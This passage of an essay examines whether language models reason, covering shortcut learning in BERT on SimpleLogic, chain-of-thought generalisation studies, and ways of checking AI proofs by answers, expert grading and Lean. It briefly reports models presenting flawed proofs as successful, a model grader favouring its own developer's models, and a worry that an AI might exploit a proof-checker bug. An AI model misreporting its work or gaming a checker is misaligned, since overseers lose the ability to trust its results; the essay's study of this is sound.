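*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proved the formal claim that Højer builds on. Any model that writes one token at a time, with a finite vocabulary and a finite context, is equivalent to a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Each state is a text that fits in the context. The proof makes no assumption about what happens inside the model.

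Their smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context of three, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. They trained a small network on a sequence in which each digit depended on whether the previous three had an even sum. A network that added up the digits would have the same transition table for the eight possible triples as one that had memorized the answer for each, so the table doesn't show which method a network uses.

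The description also fits any computer with finite memory. Such a computer has a finite number of states, and its program determines which state comes next, so it is a Markov chain in which every probability is 0 or 1. That includes a computer running a Prolog interpreter or the proof checker Lean. If fitting this description ruled out reasoning, it would rule out programs that meet the logical definition exactly. Boghossian also excludes machines, but for reasons unrelated to Markov chains.

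The size of the table also rules out the simplest version of the memory argument. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions at about 10^9632, while its training text had about 5 × 10^11 tokens. The model can't have stored more than a negligible part of the table, so it must compute nearly all of it by some more general procedure, which the term "pattern completion" doesn't identify.

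Højer could reply that the case rests on training rather than on the Markov description. But learning from statistics neither guarantees a logical procedure nor rules one out. If every answer in the training data is correct, a network that runs a correct proof procedure makes no errors on that data. A network with any other procedure that gives the same answers there also makes no errors, so the training objective scores the two equally.

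Højer's description of training also leaves out the stage in which reasoning models are rewarded for answers that pass a check. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this stage as compiling the checker's signal into the model. It still doesn't guarantee that the model reaches its answers by any particular procedure, but it rewards right answers rather than the most typical continuation.

### SimpleLogic

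Højer proposes training small transformers on artificial data with a controlled logical structure. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) had already run such an experiment in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. The experiment is now dated, because it used BERT, a language model from 2018, which answered "true" or "false" without writing any steps. It is still one of the clearest demonstrations that a network can be capable of a correct procedure but learn something else.

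They called their set of problems SimpleLogic. Each problem has some facts, some rules and a question, all in fixed wording:

- Rules: If round, then calm. If calm and tall, then proud.
- Facts: Alice is round. Alice is tall.
- Question: Is Alice proud?

The answer is "true" if the statement can be proved and "false" otherwise. Here the proof takes two steps. Problems in SimpleLogic use 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150 and up to four times as many rules as adjectives. Each rule has one to three conditions, and the proofs have a depth of 0 to 6. The adjectives are arbitrary labels, so knowing what "calm" means doesn't help.

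Zhang and colleagues first proved that BERT can solve these problems. For a BERT with n layers, some parameter values solve every SimpleLogic problem needing at most n − 2 steps. They worked out such values by hand, making the network run forward chaining, which repeatedly adds to the known facts whatever the rules yield from them.

The first layer turns each rule into a list of numbers that identifies its conditions and its conclusion and marks whether each is known to be true. In every later layer, each condition looks for a conclusion elsewhere with the same identity and copies its truth value. After copying, a true condition has a value between 0.8 and 1, and any other a value between 0 and 0.2. The network then adds the values of the three conditions, treating missing ones as true, and computes

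10 × [max(0, sum − 2.3) − max(0, sum − 2.4)].

When all three conditions are true, the sum is at least 2.4 and the formula gives 1. If one condition is not known to be true, the sum is at most 2.2 and the formula gives 0. Each layer therefore carries out one round of forward chaining. The researchers built this network, and it solved every problem up to depth 10.

The hand-set network is a strong counterexample to the claim that a statistical model can't carry out logical inference. It maps a text to probabilities, so it fits Højer's general definition of a kernel, yet on these problems it runs a sound and complete procedure. This left open whether training would find that procedure.

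To train BERT, the researchers needed a way to generate problems. Choosing evenly among all possible problems would have been useless, because over 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They used two other methods:

- *Rule-Priority* first picks how many adjectives, rules and facts there will be, then fills them in at random. Forward chaining determines the answer.
- *Label-Priority* first decides at random which adjectives are true, then picks rules and facts that are consistent with that choice.

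Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, though with different probabilities. The researchers generated 560,000 problems with each method, 80,000 at each depth, and used most of them for training and the rest for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
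| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

BERT trained on Rule-Priority problems got 95.5% of new ones right at depth 6, but only 57.3% of Label-Priority problems of the same depth, where guessing would get 50%. Forward chaining works equally well on both kinds, so the network had not learned it. Training on both kinds together didn't fix this. The new network scored 95.6% at depth 6 on new problems of both kinds, but only 55.2% on problems from a slightly changed Label-Priority method that gave more conclusions several possible proofs.

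The Rule-Priority network still solved at least 99.3% of Label-Priority problems at each depth up to 2, so it may have learned something close to the right procedure for short proofs and relied on other features for long ones. The Label-Priority network shows no sign of this, since its accuracy fell to 66.9% on Rule-Priority problems that needed only one step.

### Why the number of rules gives the answer away

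Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding a rule to a problem can make more conclusions provable but never makes a provable one unprovable. Problems with more rules are therefore more likely to have the answer "true". Among the Rule-Priority problems, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. A network can therefore do much better than chance by counting the rules, without using their content.

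To check whether BERT was using the number of rules to predict the answer, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced set of Rule-Priority problems, in which half the answers were "true" for any number of rules up to 80. The original network's score at depth 6 dropped from 95.5% to 88.3% on this set, so it had been doing this. A network trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on Label-Priority problems at depth 6, compared with 57.3% for the original network.

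Balancing requires generating many extra problems because most are thrown away. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", and p is more than half, keeping equal numbers of both answers leaves only a share 2(1 − p). Ending up with the same number of problems then requires generating 1 / (2(1 − p)) times as many. Balancing several features at once discards even more, because together they predict the answer more accurately.

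| Features of the problem | Share of "true" answers | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as many |
| 15 facts, and an average of about 2.7 adjectives per rule | 97.5% | 20 times as many |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times as many |

The second feature counts each fact as a rule with one adjective. The multiples are minimums because they cover only one combination of values, and others may be more lopsided. There are countless other features, some too complicated for a person to think of, and any of them can be combined. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all of them is computationally infeasible. They argue this from examples and do not prove it, but the steep growth in the table makes their conclusion convincing.

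Even in principle, removing *every* predictive feature would leave nothing to learn, because the correct answer can itself be calculated from the text of the problem and is therefore one of those features. A statistical shortcut differs in that its link to the answer changes with how the problems are generated, while the link between premises and what they entail does not.

### Two standards for the same network

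Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT has not learned to reason. Their standard is correctness on every problem in SimpleLogic, whatever method produced it. Khardon and Roth (1997), in *Learning to reason*, had proposed a different standard, in which learning is part of reasoning. A system first learns from its environment, storing what it learns in any form, and then answers questions about what is true there. How well it reasons depends on its success on the questions it actually meets. This approach is attractive partly because deciding what follows from a set of statements is computationally hard in general, even in propositional logic, so a system that had to handle every possible question could be too slow to be useful.

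A simple version of the standard is that, for questions q drawn from a distribution D,

P(the system answers q correctly) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the error rate one is willing to accept. The stricter standard requires this for *every* distribution D over the problems. That amounts to requiring a right answer to every single problem, at least with probability 1 − ε, because one possible distribution consists of nothing but the problem the system finds hardest.

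Suppose ε is 0.05. The network trained on Rule-Priority problems averages 98.6% on new ones across the seven depths, so by Khardon and Roth's standard it has learned to reason in an environment that produces such problems. Zhang and colleagues could accept that result and still conclude by their own standard that it hasn't learned to reason, because it averages 88.2% on Label-Priority problems and does little better than chance on the deepest ones.

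Both standards have drawbacks. If a firm insures every heavy parcel and only ever receives heavy ones, the courier's shortcut program reasons perfectly well by Khardon and Roth's standard. It stops reasoning on the day the firm changes its rule, although nothing inside the program has changed. This result is reasonable for deciding whether the firm can rely on the program that week, but odd for a definition of a process. The stricter standard avoids this problem, but it would also fail a person who can follow an argument and sometimes makes a mistake in a long one. It also treats a system that gets one problem in a billion wrong the same as one that guesses.

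The choice of definition matters most when a system's environment is likely to change, or when someone wants to use its success on one kind of problem as evidence about another. As BERT shows, a high score on the first kind alone doesn't support conclusions about the second.

### Chains of thought outside the training distribution

BERT had to answer without writing out its steps, so its failure might not apply to models that do write them out. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this with strings of letters and two main operations. One, f₁, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other, f₂, moves the first letter of the string to the end. Applying f₁ and then f₂ to ABCD gives NOPQ and then OPQN. The researchers trained small models from scratch on such problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The intermediate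 string served as the chain of thought.

On new strings with familiar pairs of operations, the models wrote the whole chain correctly every time. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible pairs (f₁f₁, f₁f₂ and f₂f₁) and tested them on the fourth, f₂f₂. Only 0.01% of the chains were fully correct, even though the training data included f₂ in both positions. The models got the first step right and the second wrong, because they followed the most similar pair from training.

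The opposite also happened when models trained only on f₁f₂ were tested on f₂f₁. They got every answer right and every intermediate step wrong. They had applied the operations in the order they were trained on, and with these two operations the order doesn't affect the result. When the researchers added a third operation for which order did matter, the answers were all wrong too.

Other changes hurt performance similarly. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on every string of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Performance on a missing kind of example improved quickly with further training in which just 0.015% of the examples were of that kind. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution, and that it comes from memorized or interpolated patterns.

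The paper also includes a theorem that the error on test problems is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. That term is 2BΔ, where B is the largest possible error on a single problem and Δ is the total variation distance. In the f₂f₂ test, no test problem could have occurred in training, so Δ is 1 and the upper limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out perfect performance on f₂f₂, and the case that the reasoning is a mirage rests on the experiments.

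### Do the toy models say anything about large ones?

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that the study used a model too small, at about 600,000 parameters, to support conclusions about reasoning models. Goedecke also argues that reasoning involves language and a choice between options. Real chains of thought contain phrases like "wait, what if we tried", whereas applying f₁ and then f₂ leaves nothing to decide, so Goedecke calls it computation. Another objection is that the study never compares its models with people, who also rely on templates, get distracted by irrelevant details and do badly outside their own field.

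In a later revision of the study, Zhao and colleagues answered the objection about size by training models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and they found the same pattern. They also further trained two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter problems. Both reached 100% on familiar combinations. On new ones, LLaMA3-8B got 8.52% fully right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, neither could solve one-step problems, and the better of the two solved 0.26% of three-step ones.

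That last result calls for caution about what the experiment measures. A model that can do two steps but not one has probably learned a rigid format from its latest training, so the result may not reflect everything it could do before. Goedecke's other objections still stand, though the one about choice has a drawback. If following a fixed procedure is mere computation, then forward chaining isn't reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues' definition has the same consequence.

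Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* and got a very different result. Each problem requires applying a series of operations to a string of symbols, such as reversing it, rotating it or removing duplicates. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 1,333 examples with three or five steps and tested it on longer problems. The table shows the percentage of nine-step problems it answered correctly, with and without written steps in both training and testing.

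| Training examples | With written steps | Without |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 22.3 | 0.7 |
| Three steps | 79.3 | 5.1 |
| Three and five steps | 90.4 | 5.7 |

If errors at each step are independent, 90.4% accuracy over nine steps means the model gets about 98.9% of individual steps right. In another test, the researchers left one operation out of all the multi-step training examples, so it appeared in training only on its own. The model still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on which operation they left out.

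Liang and colleagues explain this with a bound of their own. For a problem with T steps, the expected error on the final answer is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the individual steps:

error on the whole problem ≤ c × (error on step 1 + … + error on step T)

The constant c depends on the number of tokens in each step but not on the number of steps. For a nine-step task, the model only has to learn to carry out one step, which it then repeats nine times, provided the text contains everything the next step needs. In the format tested, each line repeats the current string and the remaining operations. Removing some of this information lowered average accuracy on seven-step problems from 85.4% to 67.6%.

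The two studies disagree less than they appear to from their headline numbers. A nine-step problem as a whole is outside the training distribution, but each step closely resembles one the model was trained on. Zhao and colleagues' models were also trained on each operation, but didn't learn to reuse it. The most likely reason is that their training had too little variety. With two operations there are only four possible pairs, so memorizing the pairs works as well in training as learning the operations. Five operations in chains of three can make up to 125 sequences, so learning the operations is much more efficient than memorizing the sequences. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

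Whether Qwen3-4B's success is pattern completion or reasoning depends on the definition of reasoning. The model completes a familiar pattern at every step, and by chaining the steps it answers questions that no single pattern covers. This is composition in Bottou's sense. Højer would point out that a 1% error rate per step still doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Learning to combine skills by trial and error

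Both of these studies trained models to imitate worked examples. Reasoning models also learn by reinforcement, which Liang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover, and the evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. *OMEGA*, a 2025 study of mathematical problem solving, supports the sceptical side. It found that reinforcement learning on two separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems that needed both.

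Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found more transfer in the number game Countdown, where the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could solve games with more numbers than they had trained on and use tree shapes they had not seen, which suggests they were reusing the smaller calculations. Some lopsided shapes remained difficult.

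How much reinforcement learning helps seems to depend heavily on what a model has seen beforehand. *Select and Improve* (2026) used problems that chain several calculations. If the earlier training included two-part problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on problems with three to five parts. Without any two-part problems it didn't help, even though the model could do each part separately. The study acknowledges that this conflicts with earlier work, in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had.

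Training on combined problems works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter one. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but that training on those skills alone may not be enough for a model to combine them.

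Practice combining two skills helps models combine three or more, which suggests they can do more than replay combinations they have seen. But in most of these experiments, models had to learn to combine skills from examples of combination, which counts against expecting a model to combine skills just because it has them all. A developer who leaves such examples out may get a model that passes every test of the individual skills but fails tasks that require combining them.

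## Judging reasoning by its results

Some people use a functional standard, under which a system reasons if it reliably solves problems that people agree need reasoning, whether it does so by following rules, completing patterns or any other means. Khardon and Roth's standard is similar, but it counts success on whatever questions a system encounters, not only those that seem to require reasoning.

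To apply the standard, testers must determine whether a system has solved a problem. They can compare its final answer with a known one, ask experts to grade a full written proof, or run a proof checker.

### Final answers

The AIME, an American school competition, is a popular test for language models because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which a program can mark instantly. But a system can produce the right number without solving the problem.

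It may have guessed. If a system solves a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance g of being right each time, then on average

score = s + (1 − s) × g

If a system guesses blindly on the questions it can't solve, a score of 70% with four options per question means that it solved only 60%. Blind guessing adds almost nothing on the AIME, where g, the chance of guessing correctly, is 0.001, but informed guesses can help much more. A model can work out a few small cases, notice a pattern and assume that it continues. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found that models often did this, and noted that it may work well when a problem asks only for a number.

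The model may also have seen the question before. Most answer-based tests are public, so their questions and answers can end up in training data. Private tests reduce this risk but make it harder for outsiders to follow progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems that had no known solutions to leak when Epoch AI chose them. A program can check any proposed solution. One of the problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions.

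Even a problem listed as open may have a forgotten solution. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), some of these had been solved years earlier.

A right answer can come from wrong steps, as when two multiplication errors cancel out. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell uses Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, as a cautionary tale. Hans could not add, but he usually tapped out the correct answer with a hoof because he stopped when the questioner's posture changed slightly at the right number.

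### Written proofs graded by experts

Petrov and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, too soon for the problems to be in the training data. Each model tried each problem four times. Four judges with Olympiad experience graded the solutions, with two judges per problem. Each problem was worth up to 7 points, for a maximum total of 42.

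The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Of the top four, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public, so leaks may have helped the other three. On contests like the AIME, leading models of the time did about as well as the best human contestants.

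Flawed logic was the most common failure. Some models skipped a crucial step, labeling it "trivial", and many used the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. Human contestants usually know when they have failed, but the models' solutions were all presented as successful except for two from o3, which included an admission that it could not give a rigorous solution.

Grading only the answer can also be too harsh. One problem asked for every k that makes a formula always produce a whole number. The model QwQ correctly worked out that k can be any even number, then gave its final answer as "2". Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single, clearly marked answer.

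Models have since scored much higher. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching the gold-medal standard. The mathematician Daniel Litt later told Epoch AI that basically every frontier model had won gold at the latest Olympiad. The results in *Proof or Bluff?* are therefore a poor guide to what models can do now. They are still good evidence about tests, because the same generation of models looked excellent when graded on final answers and poor when graded on proofs.

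Experts can also grade a proof of something that nobody knew. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A carefully scaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, and the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

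In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many n, the model's arrangements of n points have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs exactly 1 unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above 0. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them published a simpler version with comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). One of the nine, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, writes that if a person had submitted the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation.

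Experts can miss errors, however, and AI can now produce proofs faster than experts can read them. In October 2026 OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and 14 others had needed repairs. They add that such repairs are normal in frontier mathematics.

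### Proofs checked by a computer

Lean can do much of the proof checking that readers would otherwise do. People or AI systems write a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks that every step obeys fixed rules. Those rules are sound, so a proof that passes establishes its statement from the axioms, however long it is and whoever wrote it. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, or add an extra axiom, so a careful check also lists everything the theorem assumes.

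*Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the unit distance proof with no gaps marked "sorry". The Lean version assumes two earlier results from number theory, which the researchers compared with the published sources by hand. Lean has therefore checked that the new result follows if those two hold.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose the courier firm wants to prove that every parcel over 10 kg is insured, and someone writes "every parcel that weighs over 10 kg and under 10 kg is insured". No parcel fits that description, so the statement is true. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but the proof would not show whether any of the firm's parcels are insured.

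Formal statements sometimes contain mistakes. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, someone who published an early attempt at the Riemann hypothesis concedes that they misunderstood how Lean handles restrictions on a function's inputs, and that what they published was more like a sketch. Matching a formal statement to the original problem can also take judgment. Erdős left some of his problems ambiguous, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. In OpenAI's October release, 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, but as of October 10 nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

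For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had settled the statement in advance. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function ζ, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. In Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, it says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is ½.

The statement includes the condition s ≠ 1 because ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this part of Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to fit one.

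On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct on four grounds.

| What could have gone wrong | How the communities ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version |
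| The code does not compile | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves a different statement | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's |
| Some step is invalid | Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof |

To be sure of the Riemann Hypothesis result, people had to read only one short statement and the definitions behind it, not all 17 million lines. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that one independent checker checked all of it in under 28 minutes.

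A checker can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that some people feared an AI would exploit a bug to avoid doing a real proof. Breitner has seen no AI agent try this without being told to, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, to remove the worry. Con-leche accepted the proof discussed here, and it comes with a formal proof, which relies on set theory, that it can't accept a false proof.

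### How the proofs were found

Checking a proof doesn't show how it was found. The exhaustive algorithm that Newell and colleagues considered in the 1950s would eventually have produced every proof the Logic Theorist found, without judging which steps were promising.

Still, a hard enough result rules out both blind enumeration and retrieval of a complete proof. With only two options at each of 1,000 steps, there are about 10^301 possible sequences, so the models must be extremely selective about what they try, whatever their method.

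Gowers at first misheard the news about unit distances and thought the model had *proved* Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, and was relieved to learn that the model had instead found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but a proof seemed to require a major new idea. He doesn't claim that the model actually got lucky.

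To make the comparison more exact, Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. The measure is roughly

2^k + t

where k is the length of the shortest useful set of hints, in bits, and t is the time the expert then needs. The 2^k is there because an expert with no hints could try every possible set of that length. "Look for a counterexample" is one bit, though it was worth more in this case because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Gowers guesses that the unit distance problem needed fairly few hints. He thinks that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture by Erdős would have needed quite a few more.

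Bloom's account fits this. To find the counterexample, a mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect generalising the old grid to help, and know the relevant number theory. Few people met all four conditions. Bloom credits the model with superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. The account explains why people missed the construction better than how the model arrived at it.

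Later results count against the idea that AI succeeds mainly through counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. According to Leech and colleagues, only 78 of the 372 results (21%) in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples. That share doesn't test Gowers's guess about hints, since a proof may need few hints and a counterexample many.

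When a person and a model work together, as Alpöge and Claude did, a checked proof also doesn't show who supplied the decisive ideas.

### Chess, proteins and usefulness

People have misjudged a process from its results before. Playing chess at the highest level once seemed clearly to require reasoning. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second. Quanta Magazine describes how hard it had been to imagine brute-force search winning.

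One could conclude from Deep Blue's victory either that it reasoned or that chess had never needed reasoning. The functional standard can't determine which, because it depends on people agreeing which problems need reasoning, and the victory weakened their agreement about chess. Definitions that describe a process are more useful here. Nwadike and colleagues, for example, define reasoning as a search guided by what it has found so far, and Deep Blue arguably meets that definition.

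Mitchell compares reasoning models with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold works, although it relies on very complicated statistical associations that nobody fully understands. Biologists can use it without calling it a reasoner, partly because they can check its predictions against laboratory measurements. On this view, mathematicians could use a language model in the same way and verify its output.

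Sébastien Bubeck defends much the same attitude. He told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI is trying to build models that solve important problems and speed up science. For a mathematician with a proof checker, this is a good argument for using the models, and perhaps the only one needed. But it doesn't establish that they reason, since it applies equally well to AlphaFold.

### Solving problems and understanding them

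On September 11, 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), on AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. The declaration accepts that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but holds that solving problems is only a tool for reaching conceptual understanding and a proxy for it.

A Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), sets out the argument in more detail. Solving a famous problem has usually meant finding a new method or concept, which others then explained, simplified and eventually taught to students. If companies optimise for the number of solutions, they can get solutions without new ideas or the work of explaining and teaching them. The medallists warn that mass-producing verdicts of "true" or "false" could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

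In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, as well as the classification of finite simple groups, an argument thousands of pages long that no one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

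The unit distance result supports both sides. Its human readers found the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle", since it used many prime numbers where one is enough. Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether mathematicians have learned anything new from the proof. It showed that number theory is more relevant to such problems than anyone suspected, but it supplied no powerful new tools for geometry. So mathematicians did gain a good deal of understanding, although people did much of the work after the model had finished. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, similarly expects that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the October papers, if they come to understand them.

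The declaration is about what mathematicians understand, not whether the models reason. A system could reason flawlessly without helping anyone else understand the mathematics. But the medallists' point is relevant to the functional standard. Solved problems became a mark of mathematical ability when solving them required developing new ideas and explaining them to other people. The number of problems solved may not be the same evidence of ability for a system that solves them differently.

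### Where nobody can check

The functional standard requires reliable success, which a list of solved problems can't establish because it leaves out the failures. When OpenAI announced ten solutions in the summer of 2026, at a cost of under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many problems it spent $2,000 on without success. For the October release, the model is known to have tried about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results amount to roughly 9%.

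With a checker, a low success rate costs only time and money. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If a model has a 5% chance of producing a correct proof on each independent attempt, it has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one in 100 attempts. A proof checker rejects the failures and keeps a correct proof. Without a checker, the user has about five correct proofs among 95 incorrect ones, which may look just as convincing.

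Petrov and colleagues tried using language models instead of human judges to grade answers. They gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a graded answer. The table compares some of the scores these models gave, out of 42, with those from the human judges.

| Model that wrote the proofs | Human judges | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
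| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

QwQ's proofs were nearly worthless, but o3-mini ranked them above those of every other model, possibly because they were simple and easy to follow. o4-mini's grades were closest to those of the human judges, though it favoured proofs by OpenAI's models, giving them 41.3% more points. Newer graders are probably better, but someone still has to compare them with reliable human judgments before trusting them, and in many fields experts disagree about the right answer.

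Reasoning in law, business strategy and long-range forecasting is hard to judge by its results. A client who asks a model whether a contract will survive a lawsuit may wait years for a verdict, and even then a weak argument may win. Success in mathematics is only indirect evidence of how well the model handles such a question. Subbarao Kambhampati points out that mathematics and programming supply clear training signals, because a proof is either correct or incorrect and code either runs or fails. Developers can therefore train a model best in the fields where users can verify its work, so its record there probably overstates how well it does elsewhere.

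## Judging reasoning by changing the problem

If a system solves a problem by reasoning, its success should depend on the problem's structure, meaning its premises and what follows from them. It shouldn't depend much on the wording, or on whether the system has seen something similar before. Accuracy may fall somewhat as problems get larger, since anyone can slip in a long calculation, but a method that works on small problems should not suddenly stop working on larger ones.

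Researchers test for reasoning by changing a problem and comparing the results. Suppose a model correctly classifies Ana's 12 kg parcel as insured. A tester can replace Ana with Ben, reverse the courier's rule, or add thirty more rules for the model to apply first. The courier's shortcut program would still be right about Ben, but it would give the wrong answer under the reversed rule.

Some changes to a problem should not change the answer. If f(x) is the system's answer to problem x, and t is such a change, invariance requires that f(t(x)) = f(x). Other changes, such as new numbers, change the right answer, and the system then has to reach the new answer by the same method.

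| What changes | What stays the same | What a drop suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, numbers, layout, irrelevant remarks | The steps of the solution | The system relies on wording | Harder arithmetic, or trouble reading the text |
| A rule, such as the number base | The general method | The system has learned one special case | The system misread the new rule, or the rule is harder |
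| How common the task or answer is | The procedure | Familiarity guides the answer | Errors are easier to spot in ordinary text |
| Size | The rules and the method | The system can't carry the method through | Small errors add up, or the answer is too long to write |
| The whole task | Basic ideas such as shape and number | The system can't build a new method | The system misperceives the puzzle |

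### Scoring pairs of problems

One score isn't enough. In an invented example, a model attempts 100 problems and one variant of each. It solves 90 originals and 84 variants, but both versions of only 78 problems.

| | Solves the variant | Fails the variant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the original | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Fails the original | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The 90 measures how well the model does on the published test. The 84 estimates how well it would do on fresh problems of the same kind, and the difference of 6 is the average drop from changing the problems. The 78 measures how often the model solves both forms of a problem. The result changed in 18 pairs, but the average drop is small because 6 changes for the better partly offset 12 for the worse.

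If solving the original had no bearing on solving the variant, the model would solve both in about 0.90 × 0.84 × 100 ≈ 76 pairs. The hypothetical model solves both in only slightly more pairs than that, so its success on an original is almost no help in predicting whether it will solve the variant. But a model can give different answers to the same question on different attempts, so a careful tester runs the originals twice. If the model solves only 80 of them both times, randomness explains most of the inconsistency, not the change of wording.

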